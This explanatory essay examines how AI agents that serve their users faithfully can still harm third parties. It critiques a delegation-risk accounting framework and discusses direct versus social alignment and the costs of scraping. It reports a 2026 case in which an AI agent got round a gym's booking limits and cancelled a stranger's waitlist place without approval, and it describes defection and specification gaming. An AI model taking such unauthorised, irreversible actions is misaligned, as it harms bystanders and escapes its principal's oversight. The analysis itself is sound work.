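# AI agents that serve their users faithfully and harm third parties: risk accounting and liability

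## How delegation risk is calculated and whose losses it records

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for someone as well as answering questions. It may browse websites, send messages, negotiate prices, or write and deploy code. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates a task to the agent. The terms "agent" and "principal" come from the law and economics of human delegation, where a client instructs a lawyer or shareholders employ a manager. A long-standing concern in those fields is the principal-agent problem, which arises because the delegate knows things the principal does not and may have its own aims.

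A third party is anyone the agent's actions affect other than its principal and its supplier. Third parties who deal with the agent directly, such as a seller it bargains with, are counterparties. The rest are bystanders, who may never learn that the agent exists.

A faithful agent competently pursues what its principal wants and has no conflicting aim of its own, but it can still harm other people's finances, health or privacy. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision and isn't reflected in the price of the deal. Discussions of delegation usually start with the principal's fears that the agent will botch the job or be disloyal. Whether principals also notice harm to others depends partly on how they calculate the risks of delegating. One proposed method assigns a dollar figure to each loss it counts, which makes it fairly easy to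 see which losses are included.

### The formula and the research assistant

The proposal is the Delegation Risk Framework, a website by Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Its *About This Site* page says Gooen wrote it over a few days with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to about 100,000 words and is undated, though it cites work from 2024. Gooen describes it as exploratory writing with illustrative, unvalidated numbers. Its dollar figures are therefore not usable as estimates of what AI agents cost, but they do show how the accounting works.

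The central formula is an ordinary expected value:

Delegation risk = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode)

A harm mode is one specific way the delegation can cause damage. The user lists the harm modes, multiplies the probability of each by its damage in dollars, and adds up the results. Gooen's main example is a research assistant made of three components: a summarizer that reads papers, a deployer that puts code into service, and a coordinator that routes work between them and grants permissions. Each component has two harm modes. The last two columns below split each expected cost by cause.

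| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Expected cost | Accident | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents findings | 2% | $5,000 | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| Summarizer | Leaks proprietary data | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Deployer | Deploys faulty code | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $980 | $20 |
| Deployer | Causes a catastrophic breach | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
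| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 1% | $2,000 | $20 | $16 | $4 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| Total | | | | $1,770 | $1,276 | $494 |

The split between accidents and defection comes from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Decomposition*. A summarizer that misrepresents a paper has had an accident if it misunderstood the paper, and has defected if it misrepresented it strategically. Gooen attributes 1.8 of the 2 percentage points to misunderstanding and 0.2 to strategy. Defection accounts for most of the risk only in the coordinator, at $404 out of $520, because he considers a deliberate grant of excessive permissions four times as likely as a careless one.

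He separates accident risk from defection risk because they need different remedies. Testing, redundancy and more capable models reduce accident risk. Defection risk calls for alignment work, human oversight and tight limits on what a component can do. It may rise with capability, since a more capable system is also better at pursuing a wrong goal.

The principal then compares the total with a budget, $2,000 a month in this example, and can calculate how much a safeguard would reduce the total. A verifier that stops 99% of malicious deployments cuts the line item for breaches from $100 to $1. (Gooen gives the new total as $671, but $1,770 less $99 is $1,671.) A principal whose agent delegates work to a second agent is also exposed to whatever the second agent might do wrong. The framework passes this risk up the chain towards the person who gave the first instruction, but has no corresponding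 rule for risk to people outside the chain.

### Alice, Bob and the gem

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Accounting* presents the same arithmetic as a balance sheet. Alice has sold a gem for $1,000 and pays a courier, Bob, $50 to deliver it, which leaves her $950 before expected losses. There is a 2% chance that Bob loses the gem, for an expected loss of $20, and a 1% chance that he steals it, for an expected loss of $10. Her total expected loss is $30, so the delivery is worth $920 to her.

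Gooen also calculates Bob's expected payoffs. If Bob delivers the gem honestly, he expects to gain $30, a $50 fee less a $20 expected penalty for losing the gem. If he steals it, he gains $1,000 but faces an 80% chance of a $2,000 penalty, an expected loss of $600, so he delivers. When Alice hires a manager, Xavier, who hires Bob, Gooen draws up a balance sheet for each of the three, and part of the exposure moves from Alice to Xavier. An insurer can also take on Alice's exposure. For a $40 premium, her exposure falls to zero and her net value falls to $910.

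The framework can track a loss with some care as it moves from one party's accounts to another's, but the only parties with accounts are those who have agreed to the arrangement.

This illustration, which does not come from the framework, adds a cyclist to the example. Alice wants the gem delivered quickly, and the quick route runs along a busy cycle lane. Bob takes it, as she would wish, and delivers the gem intact and on time. But on any such trip there is a 0.1% chance that he hits a cyclist and causes a $50,000 injury. The cyclist's expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000, or $50.

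Alice's account still shows $30. If Bob never lost or stole anything, it would show $0, but the cyclist's expected loss would still be $50. That loss affects Alice's account only if she might have to pay for it. If she would end up compensating the cyclist in full after one such injury in ten, her expected payment would be $5, a tenth of the cyclist's expected loss, and her account would rise to $35.

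Leaving out the cyclist's $50 can change which courier Alice hires. Suppose a second courier is exactly as reliable as Bob but charges $60 and takes a route with no cyclists. Alice's balance sheet shows $910 for the second courier and $920 for Bob, so she hires Bob. For Alice and the cyclist together, Bob's delivery is worth $870 and the second courier's is worth $910. Alice would switch only if she expected to pay more than $10 of the cyclist's $50.

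Gooen's own version of the courier story has a similar incentive. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *A Walk-Through*, Bob carries $1,000 in cash, and Alice adds a locked bag, GPS tracking and a bond that he forfeits if the delivery fails. By Gooen's figures, these safeguards cut her risk from $42.50 per delivery to $5.25. Bob also has a risk score that determines how much work he gets. He can improve it by $2 if he brings his average delivery time under 30 minutes, because Alice's money is exposed for less time. Gooen has him save time by taking direct routes and doesn't mention riding faster. But a courier who rode faster would get the same improvement, and none of Alice's safeguards protects people in the cycle lane.

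### Why the injury is neither accident nor defection

Gooen writes that every harm mode in a delegation exposure is either an accident or a defection. In an accident, the system "isn't trying to cause harm" but is "failing to achieve the intended goal". In a defection, it is "effectively optimizing for something other than the principal's interests".

The collision with the cyclist is an accident in everyday English, but not under Gooen's definition, which requires both that the agent not intend harm and that he fail at the intended goal. Bob is not trying to hurt anyone, but he delivers the gem exactly as Alice wanted. He has not defected either, because he wants the fee, Alice wants a fast delivery, and the fast route serves both.

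The Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections* classifies failures a little differently but leaves the same gap. Gooen distinguishes capability errors, where the system gives a wrong answer because it is not clever enough, from alignment failures, which he describes as "correct execution of wrong goal". Neither category covers an agent that correctly executes the right goal and harms a third party, presumably because this looks like success, which it is for the principal.

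A defender of the scheme could reply that Alice's real goal was to have the gem delivered without anyone getting hurt, so a collision counts as failure and belongs under accidents. This reply works when Alice does want that and would accept a slower delivery to get it. It is much weaker when she knows about the cycle lane and prefers the speed. An analyst can always include concern for strangers in "the intended goal", but then the category depends on what the analyst thinks Alice ought to want, and what counts as faithful service is in dispute.

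The poor fit matters in practice because the category determines the remedy. Extra testing would confirm that Bob delivers gems reliably, and alignment work that brought his aims closer to Alice's would leave him on the same route. Gooen expects accident risk to fall as systems become more capable, but the cyclist cannot expect the same, because an agent that completes more of its principal's errands may well cause more of these losses. Gooen also estimates that the risk from deterministic code is about 100% accident, because such code has no goals to misalign. By that reasoning, a simple script that does exactly what its owner wants at someone else's expense would count as a malfunction.

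### Whose damage

The formula Σ P × Damage is also ambiguous, because "Damage" has no subscript to show whether it is the principal's, the cyclist's or everyone's. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary* defines a harm mode as a specific way that a delegation could cause damage, which is broad enough to include damage to the cyclist.

This problem and the missing category can each occur without the other. In an example from Gooen, Alice gives Bob a key to her office, where she keeps a list of clients with their names, addresses and purchase histories. A clever Bob could photograph the list and sell it to a competitor. That would clearly be defection, and the possibility raises Alice's expected loss from office access from $10 to more than $5,000. The calculation leaves out any losses to the clients whose addresses are sold. Conversely, if a court made Alice pay the injured cyclist, the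 formula would include the payment as her cost, but that cost would still come from neither accident nor defection.

In practice, Gooen mostly counts the principal's losses. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction* presents delegation risk as a cost that "you" accept in exchange for a capability, and the courier's harm modes in the cash example are labelled "Alice's perspective". The framework's *Core Concepts* assigns $110 of risk to an employee who can write cheques, based on clerical errors, unauthorised payments and fraud, all of which would lose the employer's money. The research assistant's damages are described as, for example, downtime, wasted effort and lost intellectual property.

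Outsiders do appear, however, most clearly in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Example* of a healthcare triage bot, which asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to care. Gooen first describes the danger to life, then prices a missed emergency at "$1M+", with the note "Wrongful death lawsuit, regulatory action". A privacy breach costs $100,000 or more in penalties and reputation, and biased recommendations cost $200,000 or more in discrimination suits and regulatory trouble. The patient's death is thus counted only as a legal cost to the provider. One entry does include a loss to someone other than the provider. An unnecessary trip to the emergency room costs $5,000, which covers both wasted resources and "patient inconvenience".

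Elsewhere it is unclear who bears the loss. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator* values a support bot's leak of customer data at $50,000, which could cover the firm's fines, the customers' losses or some of each. The framework's *Exposure Cascade* describes a board that accepts $5 million of expected harm and divides it down the hierarchy until each of 200 employees has $3,000, but it doesn't specify who would be harmed. The overview also compares the research assistant with a nuclear plant, for which a one-in-a-million yearly chance of $10 billion in damage comes to $10,000 a year. Some of that damage would presumably fall on the plant's neighbours, in which case Gooen has included bystanders' losses at least once without saying so.

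The vocabulary is not much help. In the courier walk-through, "third party" refers to Carol, who oversees the deliveries. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Managing Exposure in Power Delegation* includes the general public, but as the principal that has handed power to a leader. The glossary uses "externalities" in its entry for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which participants pay according to the costs their choices impose on others. This mechanism is close to what the cyclist needs, but Gooen lists it as a way to get truthful reports from participants and does not apply it to delegation.

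The Delegation Risk Framework comes closest to addressing victims when it discusses insurance. The fidelity policies in its *Fidelity Insurance* protect an employer against its own dishonest staff. In a speculative passage on insuring against corrupt politicians, Gooen includes one design in a table of options that pays the victims of fraud directly, and he notes that verifying their claims would be a nightmare. The framework's overview, decomposition, balance sheets and glossary contain no category for harm to third parties and no rule for when such harm counts.

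Yet *The Insurer's Dilemma*, part of the Delegation Risk Framework, already contains the argument for why the omission matters, though Gooen applies it to a different problem. An insurer called Diana refuses to cover all of Alice's losses from a risky hire, because a fully insured Alice would stop being careful. She would pick the brilliant, unpredictable candidate and supervise him less. Diana therefore insists that Alice keep part of every loss, and she audits her. Alice already has full protection from the cyclist's losses, because someone else bears them all, and she pays no premium and submits to no audit.

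### A model built on the principal's values

Gooen's framework is informal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of when a principal should delegate to an AI system whose values may differ from the principal's own. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the principal should weigh three things: the agent's alignment, its accuracy (how well its beliefs match the facts) and its reach (the acts available to it). Delegating every problem that might arise requires near-perfect alignment and complete trust in the agent's judgement. But they show that delegating in a particular context can be rational despite substantial misalignment, if the agent knows more than the principal or can do things the principal cannot.

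One advantage of the model over a list of dollar losses is that it measures outcomes by the principal's own values, which can include concern for third parties. If Alice cares about strangers, she counts the cyclist's injury even if no one could make her pay for it. Otherwise she doesn't count it, and a perfectly aligned Bob is just as indifferent. Bob's reach can make this worse, because his ability to ride a shortcut that Alice couldn't manage herself gives her a reason to hire him, even when that shortcut is what endangers the cyclist.

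## What counts as faithful service and what counts as harm to others

The courier story stipulates that Alice prefers the fast route. Real principals seldom spell out such preferences, so anyone judging whether an agent served its principal faithfully has to infer them. ABC News in Australia reported an incident on 10 August 2026 that makes a good test case, partly because only a place in a pilates class was at stake.

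### The gym booking

Andrew Bird, who is from Melbourne and runs an AI document company, was tired of competing for popular gym classes, so he asked an AI agent to book them for him. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks through a user's accounts, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the episode to 30 April 2026. Bird already used the agent for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report.

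While booking classes, the agent found that it could reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed (accounts differ on whether by weeks or months). Bird was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked about moving to the top. The agent replied that it had tried cancelling the first person's reservation, that the software had allowed it, and that Bird was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't because the software blocked it from adding someone else back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the stranger could only rejoin at the end of the queue. Nobody seems to have told them what had happened. Bird then had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw.

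Reports disagree about what Bird had asked for when the agent removed the stranger. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Bird asks the agent to move him up, and the agent then finds a way. The Next Web says the agent removed the stranger first, as an unprompted test, and cites this against the security researcher Florian Roth, who had argued that Bird explicitly asked for a move that no legitimate feature of the site offered. *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, reproduces a passage from ABC News that doesn't settle the disagreement. In it, Bird asks whether a move to the top is possible and the agent then reports that it has removed someone, but the passage doesn't show whether the removal came before or after his question.

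Nearly all of this comes from Bird, who has deleted his post about the incident and declined to be interviewed by the BBC. He also sells AI products, and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, noted considerable public scepticism for that reason. The example is useful even if he embellished it, because the question here is how to classify the events as he described them.

### Three tests of faithfulness

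An agent can be faithful to a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values, all of which Korinek and Balwit (2022) list in *Aligned with Whom?* as possible targets for alignment. Three of these are enough to produce disagreement about Bird's agent.

One way to judge faithful service is to check whether the agent's action fits the instruction as worded. Bird, in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, says he gave the agent permission to book gym classes. The early bookings were gym classes, so they fit. The removal was not a booking, and if the agent carried it out as an unprompted test, it fell outside the instruction. If it came after Bird's question, whether it fit depends on how one interprets the question. Asking whether a move to the top is possible is literally a request for information, but people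 often use such questions to ask for the thing itself.

Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT, told Information Age that the case was a "textbook alignment failure" in which the agent interpreted the goal literally. That diagnosis fits the early bookings better than the removal, because a literal agent would have answered Bird's question without changing the waitlist.

Bird could also have changed the result by adding a sentence to the prompt. The Next Web quotes Graham Barlow of TechRadar, who now ends his prompts by restricting the agent to the options an ordinary user has and forbidding irreversible actions without his approval. The early bookings and the removal would both have violated that instruction.

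A second test is whether the agent advanced the principal's interests. The early bookings clearly did, as long as the gym didn't penalise Bird for them. The removal did little for him. If one or two places came free before the class, they would go to the people who had been second and third, and if four came free, he would have got in anyway. He gained a place only if exactly three came free, and in exchange he risked losing his membership or facing a legal claim. How much that risk mattered depended on whether anyone would find out, and the stranger apparently never did. The problem with this test is that an agent looks more faithful the better it hides the harm it does to others.

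The remaining test is whether the principal would have approved the action if fully informed. Bird says he never intended to cancel anyone's place, and he asked the agent to reverse the removal when he learned of it. This is fairly good evidence that he would have refused if the agent had asked first. It isn't conclusive, because people also regret things they would have agreed to at the time, and one commenter on Schneier's post wondered why a man who had asked to move up the waitlist was alarmed when he did. Bird seems to have accepted the early bookings, since his next reported message after learning that the agent had got round the gym's limit was about the waitlist.

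| What the agent did | Instruction as worded | Bird's interests | Informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked classes early | Faithful | Faithful, unless the gym penalises him | Probably faithful |
| Removed the stranger before Bird asked about moving up | Not faithful | Doubtful | Not faithful, by his account |
| Removed the stranger after Bird asked about moving up | Faithful if he was making a request | Doubtful | Not faithful, by his account |

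The approval test is the closest to the ordinary meaning of faithful service, because it allows for careless wording and the principal's wider concerns. But it depends on whether the principal would have approved of the action, which only he can report, and he may have reasons to report it selectively.

### Overreach and intended harm

By the approval test, the removal was overreach, a step the agent's principal would have refused. Existing categories can cover this. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. Gooen's scheme has a similar entry for correct execution of the wrong goal. A risk account might still omit the stranger's loss, but a remedy that brought the agent closer to Bird's wishes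 would also have protected the stranger. ASD recommends one such remedy, having a person review and approve the agent's actions, particularly where other users may be involved.

The early bookings are harder to classify as a malfunction. The agent did what Bird wanted by a method he seems to have accepted, and other members lost the chance to book those places when they should have become available. Most of the coverage treated the early bookings as a prelude, but the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, identifies this loss of fair access as a harm.

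Overreach has to mean something narrower than doing what nobody asked for, because almost every useful action is one the user didn't explicitly outline. Someone who asks for a restaurant booking does not list the web pages to open. Korinek and Balwit point out that a principal must leave an agent some discretion in order to benefit from its knowledge and abilities. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports the view of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions, but that description is too broad to define overreach. The removal was overreach because Bird would have said no to it, not because he failed to mention cancellations.

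If Bird had told the agent to cancel the reservation of whoever was in first place, an agent that complied would pass the wording and approval tests, and the stranger would lose just as much. Bird might want the harm as a means of getting into the class, or he might want it for its own sake because he dislikes the person. Either way, closer supervision by Bird would protect nobody, so protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as software that blocks the cancellation or an agent that refuses to attempt it.

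Many cases will fall between overreach and intent, because a principal can ask for a result and prefer not to know how the agent gets it. Axios describes a pattern across dozens of AI breaches in which people set the objective and agents improvised the means. A principal in this position can say afterwards that he would have refused, and if the agent's action is irreversible, he gives up nothing by saying so. What he does after learning of the action is better evidence than any regret he expresses. Bird's report to the software provider counts in his favour. If another user heard about such a removal and sent the agent back to the same waitlist with the same instructions, that would count against him.

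### Real costs, transfers and rights

Whether the agent was faithful is a separate question from whether anyone suffered a loss that should count as harm. An agent can disadvantage someone without wronging them, and much of ordinary economic life consists of doing so.

Suppose a class has one place left, and two people each value it at $30. One of them, the principal, has an agent that books the place within the rules before the other, a stranger, can. The principal gains $30 and the stranger misses out on $30, so this is a transfer that leaves the total unchanged. Now suppose instead that the stranger already holds the place, and the agent cancels that booking to get the place for the principal. The same $30 moves from the stranger to the principal, but the stranger has also wasted $10 on travel, which is a real cost because nobody gains it. The cancellation also violates a right, because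 the place already belonged to the stranger.

The table below compares these two cases with two variations. In one, both people pay $5 for booking agents, which then race for a free place. In the other, the agent cancels the stranger's place for a principal who values it at $50.

| What happens | Change in total welfare | Stranger's claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the last free place within the rules | $0 | None |
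| Two paid agents race for the last free place | −$10 | None |
| The agent cancels the stranger's place | −$10 | $40 |
| The agent cancels the stranger's place for a principal who values it at $50 | +$10 | $40 |

Someone who counts only welfare considers the race and the ordinary cancellation equally bad, but favours the cancellation once the principal wants the place badly enough. Someone who counts only rights objects to both cancellations but not to the race, even though the race leaves the two people $10 poorer and adds no one to the class.

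Neither answer is satisfactory alone. The welfare answer would permit some theft, and it also requires a rule for combining different people's gains and losses. Adding up dollars is only one option. As Korinek and Balwit explain, a utilitarian adds everyone's utility with equal weight, while a follower of John Rawls would try to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Voting does not reliably settle such disagreements, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this problem is general. In Korinek and Balwit's summary, only a dictatorial rule is certain to turn individual preferences into a complete and rational social ranking.

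Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B and C compare, and an AI system can at least respect what they agree on. People often express this agreement as rights. Nearly everyone would accept that a gym member may not cancel a stranger's reservation. People agree much less on whether members may use software to grab free places the moment they appear, and without a rule against it, members remain free to do so.

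This makes rights look like the more practical basis for a risk account, but they tend to lag behind what technology makes possible. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. When watching people took a lot of labour, governments could afford to watch only a few high-value targets, so a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI made surveillance cheap before society had agreed on new limits. An account that recorded only violations of existing rights would have shown no loss during that interval. This is a reason to record real harm even where no one has a right to object, and to list it separately from violations.

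### What the stranger was entitled to

The $40 claim in the table assumes that the stranger already held a place in the class, but in the gym case the stranger was only first on a waitlist. The baseline for measuring the loss is the position the stranger was entitled to be in if the agent had not acted.

Suppose again that the class is worth $30 and that the person at the front of the waitlist has a 60% chance of getting in. If the stranger was entitled to a place in the class, the removal cost them $30. If they were entitled only to their position in the queue, it cost them 0.6 × $30, or $18, minus the value of their new position at the back. A 10% chance of getting in from there is worth $3, which makes the loss $15. If members are entitled only to what the software protects, the stranger lost nothing they had a right to keep, because the software allowed the cancellation.

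The queue position is the most sensible baseline, because the gym offered it and the stranger relied on it. Under the software baseline, every security flaw would count as permission to exploit it. Still, all three figures come from the same event, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one. An analyst who chooses a baseline after the losses are known can pick the one that suits the client, which for a principal's own accountant would be the one that gives zero.

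The early bookings show the same dependence on a smaller scale. If the gym limits advance booking to give all members an equal chance, each of 20 members who want a $30 place is entitled to a one-in-20 chance of it, worth $1.50. When Bird's agent takes the place early, the other 19 lose $28.50 between them and Bird gains the same amount. None of them loses enough to complain about, even if they could discover the loss. If the limit is only for the gym's administrative convenience, the other members have no claim. A commenter on Schneier's post could not see why a gym would object to early booking.

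*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) presents a formal model of an economy where AI systems act as delegates for people. It is a version of a standard economic result that states when competitive markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Assigned and protected rights are the baseline for comparing outcomes, and they stay fixed unless the model explicitly gives them a price. If a queue position is one of those rights, the comparison excludes any outcome in which Bird moves up at the stranger's expense, however much he wants the place. But the model takes the list of rights as given, so someone still has to decide whether a queue position belongs on it.

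### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit's main distinction is between an agent's service to its principal and its effect on everyone else. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. In Bird's case, these were different parties, and he was only the user and principal. A system has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. Direct alignment can fail because the operator does not work out what they want, does not convey it properly to the system, or gets a system that does not carry it out. Social alignment has the same difficulties, and its goal must also reflect the interests of people who did not set it.

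Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with Mark, who builds a recommendation system that succeeds in maximising engagement on a social network but also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed by this, they attribute the problem to a goal he specified too narrowly, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, it is a failure of social alignment. Only Mark's attitude differs between the two versions. The classification of the gym case likewise depends on Bird's reaction to the removal, and someone who doubts that he was alarmed would class it as a failure of social alignment instead of direct alignment.

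Much of the technical work on alignment concerns the direct kind. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view on which a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and a system with several principals should do the same for their combined preferences. The first formula leaves the stranger on the waitlist where the cyclist was, dependent on the principal's concern. The second does not help either, because the stranger isn't one of the principals. Perrier's model has the same limitation in its measure of disloyalty:

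D(d) = U_d − W_π(d)

Here U_d is the objective that the delegate d pursues, and W_π(d) is the welfare of its principal. A perfectly faithful delegate has a D of zero whatever it does to the other members of the gym, because they do not appear in the formula.

### Whether better direct alignment can increase harm

Better direct alignment prevents some harm to others. If the agent had understood that Bird would object, it would have left the stranger alone. But better direct alignment can also increase harm, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows when.

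Suppose 100 people ask their agents to get them into a full class. Poorly aligned agents remove a stranger from the class in 20 of these cases, regardless of what their users would want. Perfectly aligned agents remove a stranger whenever their users would approve, and only then. If five of the 100 users would approve, removals fall from 20 to five, but if 30 would approve, removals rise to 30. Better alignment increases the harm whenever the share of users who would approve of it is larger than the share of cases in which poorly aligned agents would cause it.

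This assumes that the number of tasks stays constant, which is unlikely. In Herrmann and colleagues' model, principals have reason to delegate more as their agents become better aligned. If only five in 100 would approve of removing a stranger but people delegate five times as many bookings, there are 25 removals, more than the poorly aligned agent caused.

Korinek and Balwit's argument is conceptual, and they offer no data for estimating either share. The gym case suggests that the answer will vary with the kind of harm. Most people would probably balk at removing an identifiable stranger from a queue, but far fewer would refuse an early booking that costs 19 unknown people $1.50 each. Bird objected to the removal but seems not to have minded the early booking. If he is typical, better direct alignment will reduce the flagrant wrongs that principals recognise and disown, but increase the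 small, dispersed losses that they never have to think about.

Direct and social alignment do coincide for a principal who gives other people's welfare as much weight as their own, although Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. For everyone else, society has mostly imposed norms on the people who operate AI systems and left them to control the systems. Korinek and Balwit argue that this suffices only if operators fully comply with the norms and their systems are perfectly aligned with the operators. Where either condition fails, they favour imposing norms on the AI system directly. By Bird's account of the removal, he respected the norms but his agent did not follow his wishes. With the early bookings, the agent gave him what he wanted, and the gym's limit failed to constrain him.

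## Scraping and automated website access

Agents now use many websites for their principals. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest replacement pump for a dishwasher. A person might open five or six product pages before choosing one, but an agent can open several hundred, because each request (a message asking a server to send a page or file) takes very little of the user's time or money.

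When an agent faithfully carries out the thorough search its user wanted, the site pays for the computing and bandwidth behind every reply. If the user reads the agent's summary and never opens the site, the site may also lose the advertising revenue, donations or volunteers that visits bring. When the agent logs in to the user's account, the site loses some control over who or what is operating its accounts. The server capacity is a real cost, whereas lost advertising revenue is closer to a transfer, because shoppers who skip the adverts, and perhaps rival sellers, gain some of what the site loses.

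A scraper is software that collects data from websites in bulk, and a crawler is a scraper that follows links from page to page. Many crawlers gather training data for AI companies, so their principal is a company rather than a shopper, but the site receives the same sort of request as it would from a shopper's agent and pays a similar bill for serving it.

### Measured burdens on Wikimedia and other hosts

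Some of the best evidence comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and the image library Wikimedia Commons. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (April 2025), its staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported that bandwidth used to download images, video and other multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models.

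The foundation also found that bots produced 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views, figures repeated in Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). By these figures, a bot's page view generated about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Slides by the Wikimedia Foundation explain the difference. The foundation has two main data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of popular pages close to readers. This system can absorb sudden spikes of human interest, such as the one in May 2025 when the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. A crawler that works through every obscure page benefits much less from the caches, so more of its requests reach a main data centre.

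The 65% figure rests on a fairly rough method. While moving some of their systems, the staff noticed that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code that browsers normally execute when they load a page. This is decent evidence that the rest was automated, but it doesn't show who sent it or why. The foundation has not named the operators, as heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* points out, and the figure doesn't separate bulk training crawlers from agents carrying out tasks for individuals.

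Smaller hosts report similar trouble. The news site LWN.net said in January 2025 that scrapers were slowing it down for everyone, according to heise online. Techdirt reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with crawlers and that suing is not a practical option for them. In a March 2025 post titled *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote that he was spending 20% to 100% of his time in any given week fending off crawlers. Defences against scrapers may also block ordinary readers, because scrapers increasingly route requests through home internet connections to pass as people.

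Lost visits are harder to attribute to agents. After unusual traffic from Brazil in May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation improved its bot detection and then found that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation, quoted in FlowingData (2025), said that generative AI and social media have changed how people look for information, with search engines often answering questions directly from Wikipedia. That explanation is plausible, but the 8% covers every cause of the decline, and agents may account for only a small part of it. Fewer readers also means fewer potential donors and editors. In April 2026, the foundation's draft annual plan described "unprecedented increases in bot traffic", declining page views and fewer referrals from Google (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). This supports the 2025 finding that page views are falling but doesn't update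 the 8% estimate.

*Mining the commons*, an article on Wikipedia and AI companies, argues that readers who donate to keep the servers running end up subsidising the training of proprietary models. The Wikimedia Foundation sells high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise, and Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales publicly urged AI companies in November 2025 to pay for it. It would be difficult to set a fair price based on the value of the data because, as Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects* observes, it is hard to say how much any single source contributes to a model trained on so much material. A price based on what the requests cost the host would at least use something the host can measure.

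### An example in cents

An example with invented numbers shows how far a faithful agent's requests can exceed the number that is best for the user and the site together. Suppose n requests are worth 20√n cents to the user, so each additional request is worth less than the last. Each request costs the user 1 cent and the site 4 cents.

At n requests, one more is worth about 10/√n cents. The user gains from further requests until this falls to the user's own cost, c, which gives

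n = (10 / c)²

With c at 1 cent, the user's best number of requests is 100. They are worth $2 and cost the user $1, for a gain of $1, while the site loses $4. If the user also had to count the site's loss of 4 cents per request, c would be 5 cents and the best number would be 4. The user would then gain 36 cents and the site would lose 16, for a combined gain of 20 cents.

Now suppose that the user's cost falls to a quarter of a cent.

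| | User's cost is 1 cent | User's cost is 0.25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| User's best number of requests | 100 | 1,600 |
| User's gain | $1 | $4 |
| Site's loss | $4 | $64 |
| Combined result | −$3 | −$60 |
| Best number for both together | 4 | About 6 |

When the user's cost per request falls fourfold, the number of requests rises 16-fold, because it varies inversely with the square of that cost. The number that would be best for the user and the site together hardly changes, because the site's cost of 4 cents now makes up nearly all of the combined cost of a request.

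The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls fourfold in six to seven months. A user's cost per request won't fall as fast, because it also includes bandwidth and waiting time, and a simple crawler barely uses a language model. But the model makes up a large part of the cost for agents that read and reason about every page. As models get cheaper, the gap for these agents should widen between the number of requests that is best for the user and the number that is best for the user and the website together.

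An agent that stopped at four requests out of consideration for the site would reduce its user's gain from $1 to 36 cents, which would probably count as an accident under Gooen's scheme. If the site could charge 4 cents a request, the user would choose to stop at four out of self-interest. A fixed limit of four requests would have the same result here, but it would also stop a user who had a good reason to read 400 pages and was willing to pay for them.

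### How US courts have counted the cost

American courts first dealt with automated requests through trespass to chattels, an old civil claim for interfering with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge ran a site that let people compare listings from several auction houses. Its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, which by eBay's account was at most 1.53% of the requests it received. A federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop anyway. He reasoned in part that if he refused, other companies would probably crawl eBay too, and their combined load could impair its servers.

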